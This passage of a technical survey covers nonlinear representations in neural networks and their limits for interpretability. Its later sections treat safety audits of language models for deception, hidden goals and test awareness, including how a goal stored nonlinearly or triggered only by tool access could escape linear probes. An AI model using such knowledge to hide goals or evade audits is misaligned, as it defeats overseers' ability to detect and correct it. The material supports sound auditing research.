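|---|---|---|---|
| Days and months | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B | Circle | No |
| Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | Spiral | Not because of its shape |
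| Chemical elements | Llama 3 70B | Spiral | Not because of its shape |
| The token "an" | GPT-2 Large | Centroid affinity | No, if the feature is the next token |
| Companies and their chief executives | GPT-J, OLMo 7B | None found | Unknown |

The shape of a curve is never enough to defeat a linear readout if each value of the feature has its own point on the curve. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the points for the different values. For a hidden state x, compute the sum

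pₖ · x − ‖pₖ‖² / 2

for each value k. The largest sum belongs to the point nearest to x. This follows from expanding the squared distance between x and pₖ, and it works for a circle, a spiral or any other arrangement of distinct points.

On a flat spiral, for example, the numbers 5, 15 and 25 might lie on one ray at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the centre. No single threshold along the ray picks out 15. But the sums for the three numbers are x − 0.5, 2x − 2 and 3x − 4.5, where x is the distance. At x = 2 they are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the sum for 15 is the largest.

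In practice, each value forms a cloud of points because the context varies, and the method works only if the clouds are small compared with the gaps between them. Linear readout fails when other information splits a value's cloud into separate pieces with other values between them. This happens in the onion representation, where the coefficients of *a* for lists with *a* in second place alternate with those for other lists.

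A spiral could still keep linear probes from reading a coarser property, such as whether a number is odd. If the last digits 0 to 9 lie in order around a circle, odd and even digits alternate, and no flat boundary in the plane of the circle separates them. But the model could easily store oddness along a separate direction as well, so a counterexample would have to show that linear probes for oddness fail on the layer's whole state and that the model uses oddness.

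The entry for "an" comes from the last layer. If the feature is that the model is about to produce "an", the output layer already reads it linearly, by computing a score for each token and favouring the token with the highest score. The entry for chief executives records a failed search for a linear map from one hidden state to another. The search may have failed because the model uses a nonlinear code, or because it stores each company's chief executive separately, with no general rule.

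The definition Lee and colleagues propose supports a stricter reading of their table. They count a feature as linearly represented if some weighted sums predict it with an error below a chosen limit, and they explicitly allow picking the largest of several sums. The circle of days meets this definition, although they list it as evidence against the hypothesis. They also distinguish forming a representation from using it, and showing use requires an intervention. A full counterexample would therefore need a linear readout that fails, a nonlinear one that succeeds on the same states, and an edit to the nonlinear code that changes the output as predicted. No entry in the table is shown to meet all three conditions in a pretrained language model.

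Lee and colleagues deliberately surveyed work that uses the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", so a study that found a nonlinear code under another name could be missing from their survey.

Steering failures are weaker evidence of nonlinear representations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studied steering in Llama 2 7B Chat across 36 behaviour datasets. Adding a vector worked less reliably when examples with and without the behaviour overlapped along that vector. The thesis suggests that some behaviours are represented nonlinearly. The overlap would also appear if the vector pointed in a poor direction or the model barely represented the behaviour, so the result helps identify behaviours to investigate but doesn't establish how the model represents them.

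### Which searches could have found an onion representation

An attention head could write an onion representation in a single step. Its output is a sum of vectors, one for each earlier token, weighted by the attention that token receives. If three tokens receive weights of 0.641, 0.256 and 0.103, each weight is 0.4 times the one before, and the scale of each vector encodes its position in the list. These are also the final weights in the worked example of a GRU with closing gates.

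Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) describe a method that could help locate such heads in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They average what each head writes for each type of token across a large collection of text, and treat departures from that average as context-specific computation. When they ranked heads by these departures, they found some that deal with position. Such a head could write an onion representation only if it marks position by the size of its output, not just the direction.

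A test for this should examine short lists and compare the logarithm of the size with position, because an ordinary linear correlation could miss a steep decay in a long text. If the size at each of 100 positions were 0.4 times the size at the previous one, nearly all the change would happen in the first few positions, and the correlation between size and position would be only −0.26.

The other methods differ widely in what they could have found:

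| Search | Could it find an onion representation? |
|---|---|
| Linear probes on raw states, rescaled states and length | No. The first two would fail together, and length does not give the order |
| Scaling or rotating whole states | No. Neither change targets a single token in the list |
| Copying subspaces after a learned rotation | No. It would fail, but overlapping linear codes also make it fail |
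| Comparing a linear probe with an ordinary nonlinear one | Only for very short lists |
| Onion probe and onion intervention, with a linear probe as a check | Yes |

An ordinary nonlinear probe can decode many magnitude codes, as the puzzle model showed, but it failed on the 64-unit GRUs that almost certainly used an onion representation. None of the transformer studies described here applied the onion probe or the onion intervention, so the absence of onion representations from the list of candidates is weak evidence that language models lack them.

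A better reason to expect these representations to be rare in transformers is that a transformer keeps a separate state for every token and can look back at any of them, whereas a GRU has to fit the whole list into one state. Packing several tokens into one state would be most useful where a model cannot look back. Researchers could test this by training a transformer to repeat short lists while blocking attention to the original tokens, so that the whole list has to pass through one token's state. They could then run the 2024 tests on that state and compare models of different widths to see whether the code becomes linear as the state gets larger, as it did in the GRUs.

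## What sparse dictionaries do with nonlinear codes

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for nonlinear codes in language models without labels or a guess about what the model stores. But an autoencoder is trained to reproduce hidden states, and it can reproduce an onion representation or a magnitude code almost perfectly without giving the stored feature its own latent.

### A perfect reconstruction of a list

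Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for each token direction in the toy onion representation. The list (b, a, a) has the state b + 0.56a, so the latent for b gets the coefficient 1, the latent for a gets 0.56, and the reconstruction is exact with only two active latents.

No latent indicates where *a* occurred. The size of the coefficient on the *a* latent encodes the positions instead, so 0.56 = 0.4 + 0.16 means second and third place. The inputs that activate this latent most are lists that start with *a*, so a researcher might label it "*a*, especially early in the list". That label is accurate, but it does not explain how the network determines what to output second.

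A larger dictionary does not help, because the vectors for *a* at different positions all point in the same direction. A histogram of the coefficient would be more useful. With three positions, the coefficient takes only eight values, and such regular clusters would be a reason to suspect a code based on scale.

Reconstruction error can also be low when the autoencoder has lost most of the list. The first two tokens of a nine-token list account for about 97 per cent of the variance, so an autoencoder that kept only those two would have a very low error.

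Something similar happens in real models, although the lost content there need not be nonlinear. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few very large activations put most of the variance along one direction. If that direction has a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of everything else ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

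In Qwen 2.5 7B, w is about 0.999. The autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but only 67 per cent of the variance outside the main direction. Delisle and Tan then removed the main direction before training and added it back afterwards, which reduced the error on the remaining content by 33.9 per cent in Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models tested.

### Latents for a magnitude code

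In the earlier example of four points on a line, the feature is present at −1 and +1 and absent at −3 and +3. One latent can pick out +3 by being active only above 2, and another can pick out −3, but no single latent can be active at only the two middle points.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves when ReLU latents, the standard design, can separate a concept. The paper uses the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest convex region that contains them.

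- One latent is enough if and only if the concept's hull does not touch the hull of everything else.
- A group of latents, all of which must be active, is enough if and only if the concept's hull contains none of the other points and none lie arbitrarily close to it.

The middle points have a hull from −1 to +1. This lies inside the hull of the outer points, so one latent fails, but it contains neither outer point, so two latents together can work. The theorem shows only that suitable latents exist, not that training finds them. In this case, training would probably prefer a different pair:

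| Projection | Feature | Usual pair: positive part, negative part | Alternative pair: rising, falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Absent | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| −1 | Present | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |
| +1 | Present | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| +3 | Absent | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

In both pairs, subtracting the second coefficient from the first gives the projection exactly. In the alternative pair, both latents are active only when the feature is present. But the usual pair, which encodes the feature in the size of a coefficient, never has more than one active latent, and its coefficients add up to 2 on average, compared with 3 for the alternative. The usual pair therefore has a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up coefficients.

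The theorem is harder on the onion representation. With lists of two tokens, (a, a) has the state 1.4a and (b, a) has the state b + 0.4a. Mixing these in the proportions 60 to 40 gives

0.6 × 1.4a + 0.4 × (b + 0.4a) = a + 0.4b

which is the state for (a, b). The latent's boundary is flat, so any latent that is active for (a, a) and (b, a) must also be active for (a, b), where the second token is b. Even a group of latents that must all be active therefore cannot pick out the lists with a in second place.

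### What each design assumes

Other designs choose active latents differently. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest coefficients. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each design can recover only concepts arranged in certain ways. ReLU and JumpReLU latents are active on one side of a flat boundary, so they suit concepts that a single threshold can separate. Whether a TopK latent is active depends on the other latents' coefficients, which suits concepts that lie at different angles and have the same number of dimensions. The paper cites onion representations as evidence that a single threshold cannot separate some concepts.

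The test used six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. Each autoencoder had 128 latents. Each latent's score was F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of points activating the latent that belong to the cluster, and recall R is the share of the cluster's points that activate it. A perfect latent scores 1.

ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a far cluster but at most 0.5 on a near one. The near score is low because a latent that points at a near cluster has a projection of 1 for that cluster and 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 for each of its two far neighbours, so it is active for all three. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.5. Tilting the latent towards one neighbour could exclude the other and raise the F1 to about 0.67, but no single latent could do better without missing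 part of the near cluster. TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, even though all six clusters lie at different angles.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, which scored 1 on both clusters. Each latent has a prototype, a point in the space, and the latent's coefficient depends on how close the hidden state is to that prototype compared with the others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the general distinction as one between concepts as directions and concepts as points. It notes that point-based methods rebuild a state as a weighted average of landmarks, so a state's distance from the origin matters as well as its direction.

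SpaDE could handle the four points by putting prototypes at −1 and +1, although the feature would then have two latents. It is less suited to an onion representation, where each separate point is a whole list. With two positions and 30 symbols there are 900 lists, and a prototype for each would describe the complete list instead of the token at each position. Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another, whereas tokens at different positions can occur together.

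In a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. This gap is only limited evidence of a nonlinear code, because autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the state rather than to predict the labels. A linear probe trained on the labels might still have found a good boundary.

### Matching pursuit and peeling

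The designs above compute all their coefficients from the original hidden state. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, instead finds the dictionary direction with the largest projection, subtracts that projection from the state, and repeats the search on what remains. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds this procedure into an autoencoder called MP-SAE, and cites onion representations among its reasons for looking beyond linear readouts.

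The procedure resembles peeling, but it differs in how much it subtracts. Here are both on the state b + 0.56a:

| Step | Matching pursuit subtracts | Remainder | Peeling subtracts | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 0.56a | b | 0.56a |
| 2 | 0.56a | 0 | 0.4a | 0.16a |
| 3 | Nothing | 0 | 0.16a | 0 |

Matching pursuit removes everything along the chosen direction, so it merges the two occurrences of token a and ends with the same coefficients as the ordinary autoencoder. If no token repeats, it picks the tokens in the order of the list, but sorting an ordinary autoencoder's coefficients by size would give the same order. To decode repeats, it would have to subtract only the amount that belongs to the current position. Csordás and colleagues' onion probe does this, but it learns from labelled lists.

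Matching pursuit helps mainly when dictionary directions overlap. Suppose the dictionary contains b = (1, 0) and c = (0.8, 0.6), and the state is b alone. The projection on c is 0.8 even though c is absent. Matching pursuit subtracts b first, which leaves nothing for c to match. A one-step encoder could bring c's activation to zero with an offset of −0.8, but it would then also miss c whenever c was present on its own at less than 0.8. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues more generally that overlap limits one-step encoders.

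*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested sparse autoencoders on a tree of 20 synthetic concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Parents were perpendicular to children, while concepts on the same level could overlap. Ordinary ReLU autoencoders and BatchTopK autoencoders, which limit the number of active latents across a batch of inputs, mixed the children with their parents. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which is designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure when the overlap was low or moderate, but did worse on both when it was high.

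On four image and image-text models, including CLIP and DINOv2, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other designs with the same number of active latents. CLIP represents images and captions in one space. Most latents of the ordinary autoencoders responded to only one of the two, while many of MP-SAE's responded to both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* treats the better reconstruction as indirect evidence of features that a linear encoder cannot recover. But better handling of overlapping linear features would also improve reconstruction, and the synthetic tree contained only features of that kind. The paper also warns that the method selects latents greedily, so an early mistake can spoil later steps, and that it may work poorly on unstructured or heavily entangled features.

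### The error that no linear map predicts

Sparse autoencoders for language models always leave some error, which might contain nonlinear features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They trained a linear map to predict the error vector from the hidden state, using 150,000 states for training and 97,000 for testing. The map typically explained about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent across autoencoders.

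In the middle layers, the part of the error that the map could not predict stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, when the number of active latents was fixed. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will not remove it. When the researchers put the reconstruction back into the network, this part of the error harmed the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

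Nonlinear features can contribute nothing to this "nonlinear error", though the two are easy to confuse. The toy onion adds nothing to it whether or not the dictionary has a latent for a. Without the latent, the error on b + 0.56a is 0.56a, which a linear map predicts perfectly by projecting the state onto a. With the latent, there is no error. The four points also add nothing, because their projection is a linear function of the state even though the feature is not.

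The autoencoder can create nonlinear error. If a latent stays at zero for coefficients below 0.2, the error is 0.16a when a occurs only in third place and zero when a occurs earlier, a pattern no linear map reproduces. An onion representation could therefore produce nonlinear error through the tokens with the smallest coefficients, but so could any ordinary feature that is sometimes weak.

Engels and colleagues reach a similar view. They divide the autoencoder's error into three parts: linear features it has not learned, "dense" content that may include onion features, and mistakes it introduces. To test whether they could tell the last two apart, they added known amounts of noise to artificial states and their reconstructions. Their estimate of dense content correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the states, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added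 to the reconstructions. They conclude that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced mistakes but may include some dense content.

Another test kept the dictionary fixed but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a stepwise method related to matching pursuit. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The result is some evidence against the suggestion in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that a stepwise encoder could recover features from this error. A dictionary trained for stepwise encoding from the start might still do better.

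### Interactions between features

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, asked whether combinations of features account for the reconstruction error. Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the autoencoder's error from the active latents and their coefficients. The second model had linear terms, which add up the coefficients with new weights, and nonlinear terms, which use products of pairs of coefficients.

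The linear and nonlinear terms together reduced the error by 23.4 per cent. The linear terms supplied 95.5 per cent of the correction and the nonlinear terms 4.5 per cent. Part of the linear gain may have come from compensating for error that the comparison itself introduced by keeping only the 250 strongest latents for each input. The autoencoder's error was 0.37 under that limit, compared with 0.14 in its original training.

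Training everything together did better, with an error 41.3 per cent below that of an ordinary autoencoder. The nonlinear terms again had a small share of the weight, and their benefits largely overlapped with those of the linear terms. Claflin nevertheless argues that networks store features and their interactions in two complementary ways. In one experiment that supports this, changing a learned combination affected formal and emotional words in a way that was not the sum of two separate effects (p = 0.027). This evidence is modest because it comes from a single combination, chosen for its strong response to formality and emotion.

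A network can store an interaction between features linearly. For example, it can compute that a text is both formal and emotional, then store the result along its own direction, where a linear probe could read it. If a dictionary lacked that direction, products of its latents would help predict its reconstruction error, even though the code is linear.

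## What a negative probe result is worth in a safety audit

AI companies use probes and sparse autoencoders to audit language models before release. Auditors look for internal states that indicate a model is deceiving people, pursuing a hidden goal or treating the situation as a test. They can check a positive result in other ways, but a negative result may mean either that the model lacks the state or that it holds the state in a form these methods cannot read.

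### How auditors look inside a model

Anthropic has described several such audits in detail. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers probing the model's internal representations of being tested, and inhibiting them to see how its behaviour changed. Anthropic's 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation oracles. Attribution graphs trace how latents affect each other and the output, and activation oracles are language models that answer questions about hidden states.

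The audit of Claude Mythos Preview used a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*. The autoencoder's latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and auditors used gradients to estimate which latents most affected the model's behaviour.

By November 2026, Anthropic was scoring evidence from interpretability readouts. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator reviewed each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10 for signs that the model knew it was being tested. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect this awareness to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that level, up from 32 per cent for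 the earlier Opus 5. A score of 1 means that the state is "absent from the readouts", which is suitably careful wording because the model may still have a state that the readouts miss.

### Claims that rest on finding nothing

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Two of its main claims are that the audit found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the audit. Inferring from the first claim that the model has no such goals depends on the second. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees with the first claim but rates its position on the second as "uncertain".

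Researchers spent several person-weeks studying the model's internals, and Anthropic thought this would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in many contexts. It did not expect the work to catch goals that were inactive in the contexts studied. It accepted that nobody yet understands these models well enough to rule out deception by studying their internal states alone, so its case also relied on behavioural tests and monitored use.

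METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident. Its doubts were mainly about the model recognising tests and misbehaviour the audit had missed, rather than about nonlinear codes. It also pointed out that Anthropic never said how much misaligned behaviour would count as a sign of a dangerous goal.

For an April 2026 Anthropic report on Mythos Preview, auditors inhibited the model's representations of being tested and repeated their behavioural tests. The model became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model would not behave worse in situations it represented as real. The company had no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose such behaviour, and it relied mainly on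 monitoring real internal use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the alignment assessment as one of four reasons to think that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment to "low rather than very low" because of the models' behaviour in a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

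### From a failed readout to absence

A failed linear probe shows at most that the property is not linearly accessible in the hidden states tested, on the inputs used. Even this conclusion requires good labels, enough data and, as the Othello results showed, the right variable. To conclude that the model lacks the property, an auditor must also rule out nonlinear codes, other layers and other inputs.

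Nonlinear codes limit what the audit of Mythos Preview can show. An autoencoder trained on one layer might have no latent for a state that the layer holds as a magnitude code, even if a nearby layer holds the same state linearly. Inhibiting the representations of being tested has a similar weakness if the method removes only certain directions, because any awareness stored nonlinearly could remain and still make the model behave better than it otherwise would. The modest rise in misuse shows that the inhibited representations affect the model's behaviour, but they may not include all of its awareness of being tested.

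How much a negative result should reassure an auditor depends on how often the method finds a hidden goal when there is one. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10 per cent chance that the model has a hidden goal, and the method never raises a false alarm:

| Chance that the method finds an existing goal | Chance of a hidden goal after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
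| 90% | 1.1% |

The lowest detection rates in the table are realistic for a hard case. Anthropic planted a hidden motivation in a model and asked auditors to find it. Roborhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* reports that the auditors succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time with older interpretability tools, and 12 to 15 per cent with a new one, the natural language autoencoder. The low rates could have many causes, including where the auditors chose to look, so they are not evidence that the model stored its motivation nonlinearly.

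*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool in which one copy of a language model learns to describe a hidden state in words and another learns to rebuild the state from that description. In an audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. This readout is nonlinear, so in principle it could decode codes that a linear probe misses. But its training rewards accurate reconstruction, and describing content that accounts for little of the variance, such as the later tokens of an onion representation, does little to improve reconstruction. Because a powerful language model writes the descriptions, they may also include inferences that the audited model never made.

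Planting a known problem is the best way to measure what an audit can find. By April 2026, Anthropic had run four exercises with deliberately misaligned models. The audits caught most of the problems in the earlier exercises, but the latest audit missed a model that wrote flawed code only after using the same external memory file across several contexts. Anthropic's separate monitoring did detect the behaviour. The exercises varied how the models misbehaved but not how they stored their goals. An audit that relies on linear methods should therefore also include a model with a known magnitude code or onion representation, to measure how often the audit misses such representations.

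### Why the gap may be serious

Csordás and colleagues argue that researchers who want to certify that a model is safe, or to find a dangerous mechanism before it causes harm, cannot assume in advance what form the mechanism takes. They worry that the field is converging on methods that can find only linear solutions.

Sharkey and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that interpretability methods inherit the assumptions behind them. This matters most when an audit combines several methods. Three independent methods that each miss half of all hidden goals would together miss one in eight. If they share an assumption and all miss the same half, the three together would still miss half.

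A linear search can give the wrong answer in large models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for neurons that respond to the size of a number in 17 language models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, the activations of the top-ranked neurons all rose or fell steadily. In every model, a quadratic fit also found bell-shaped neurons, which respond most to numbers in the middle of the range.

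The linear ranking misses these neurons because their activations rise and then fall as the number increases. If a neuron's activations for the numbers 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, their correlation with the number is exactly zero, but a quadratic curve explains 92 per cent of their variation. A researcher who relied on the linear ranking could have concluded that none of the 17 models had bell-shaped number neurons. That researcher would have been wrong about how the models represent numbers, but could still have seen that they do, because the other neurons tracked the number linearly.

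Training can make the problem worse, because a model trained against a linear probe may keep the same information in a nonlinear form.

### Why the gap may be modest

Linear probes have worked well on most properties researchers have tried. Wu and colleagues read the latitude and longitude of cities linearly from all 17 models, and linear probes also read truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment well in most models tested. Some states that auditors care about also leave clear signals. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. In June 2026, Anthropic reported evidence from Claude Mythos 5's internals that the model represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them.

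These successes are reassuring, but they are not a random sample. Researchers are more likely to publish a probe that works, and they can only test properties for which they have labels. A goal that a model has successfully hidden is much harder to label than the latitude of a city.

A more theoretical argument is that a network must itself decode any information it uses. Each neuron starts by computing a weighted sum, and the output layer is a linear readout, so an auditor who probes every layer might expect to find the property in linear form somewhere. Probing every layer would have worked on BlueDot's puzzle model, where linear probes failed at one layer but succeeded at the layers on either side. It would also work on the GRUs that repeat lists, if the auditor probed them at every output step, because each token becomes linearly readable when the network is due to output it.

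The argument fails if the network decodes the property only in situations that the audit never creates. Suppose a model needs to know whether exactly one of two clues, d₁ and d₂, is present, but acts on this only when it has access to a certain tool. Let each clue be 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let R be 1 if the model has the tool and 0 if not. Two units are enough:

- u₁ = max(0, d₁ − d₂ + R − 1)
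- u₂ = max(0, d₂ − d₁ + R − 1)

| d₁ | d₂ | Exactly one clue? | u₁ + u₂ without the tool | u₁ + u₂ with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |

A weighted sum of the two units gives the answer when the tool is available. Otherwise, both units output zero, and the answer is present only as the exclusive-or of the two clues. If the audit never provides the tool, linear probes will fail at both layers, even though the model will use the property as soon as it has the tool. A small nonlinear probe could find the property without the tool, but it would also find it in a model that stores the same clues and never compares them.

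A network can also decode a property over several steps, as the GRUs do. A language model can take some of these steps within its layers while processing a single token. To take more, it has to pass its results through the tokens it writes, where an auditor may be able to read them. Anthropic argued similarly that information missing from Opus 4.6's written reasoning cannot take part in long step-by-step thinking. As a test, it replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Performance did not fall, which suggests that the model was not hiding useful information in its exact wording. METR doubted that mathematics is where a model would gain most from hidden reasoning.

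If Anthropic is right, a language model would struggle to unpack a long onion representation without leaving a trace in the text it writes. A short one is a more realistic concern, because the model could unpack a few items within its layers.

### A sequence of checks

After a linear probe fails, an auditor can try more flexible ones. The table lists what each check adds and what it can still miss.

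| Check | What it can find | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at every layer and token | Properties stored along directions or around circles | Magnitude codes, exclusive-ors and later tokens in an onion representation |
| Quadratic probe | Simple magnitude codes, norm codes and exclusive-ors of two features | Onion representations and many digit codes |
| Small neural network | Codes with more complicated boundaries | Long onion representations |
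| Step-by-step decoder | Onion representations | Codes that need a different decoding procedure |
| Intervention | Whether changing the code changes the output | Effects that appear only in untested situations |

A quadratic probe fits a weight to each square and pairwise product of the activations. A hidden state with 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million of these, so fitting the probe would take a lot of data. The entrant who solved BlueDot's puzzle used only the eight directions with the most variance. In a large model, doing this could discard a weak but important signal. Auditors could instead learn a few directions from the labels.

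No quadratic probe can read the second token in the toy onion representation. If two-token lists contain only a and b, the two coefficients add up to 1.4, so the coefficient of a determines the whole state. The second token is a when this coefficient is 0.4 or 1.4, but not when it is 0 or 1. As the coefficient increases through these four values, the right answer changes three times, but a quadratic can change sign at most twice. In a nine-token list, the right answer for the ninth token changes 511 times.

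The 128-unit GRUs show how much the choice of decoder can matter. The ordinary nonlinear probe decoded only about half of their lists. Csordás and colleagues decoded 86 per cent with a recurrent probe that did not receive its own outputs, and all of them with one that did, which matched the way the network itself reads the list. For a hidden goal in a language model, nobody knows the right procedure in advance, so a failed step-by-step decoder rules out only a goal that its particular procedure could read.

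Random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, detect only memorisation, so the auditor should also train the same type of probe to predict combinations of features that the model has no reason to compute. If the probe predicts those as well as it predicts the real property, its success on the real property is weak evidence that the model computes it.

Auditors should also test each probe on kinds of examples that were not in its training data, such as a kind of deception it has never seen. Wu and colleagues found that, in one typical model, the neurons that best picked out a concept separated it from other text by about six standard deviations on the data used to choose them, but only about two on new data. For several concepts, the chosen neurons did worse than neurons chosen for made-up concepts. A probe that fails this test may have learned the examples instead of the concept.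 The model might also represent different kinds of deception differently, in which case each kind needs its own probe.

If a probe succeeds, the auditor can edit the code it found and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. A failed edit is also weak evidence, because the result depends on the edit's layer and strength. Wu and colleagues steered models towards concepts such as Paris and counted how many concepts passed their controls. With a fixed layer and strength, only 25 per cent passed in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When they chose the layer and strength using other concepts, 79 per cent passed, though this test also used a larger set of concepts. As the edit got stronger, its effect peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined.

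The auditor should repeat the intervention with the tools, permissions and memory that the model will have in real use. In the example with two clues, editing a clue could change what the model does only if the model has the tool.
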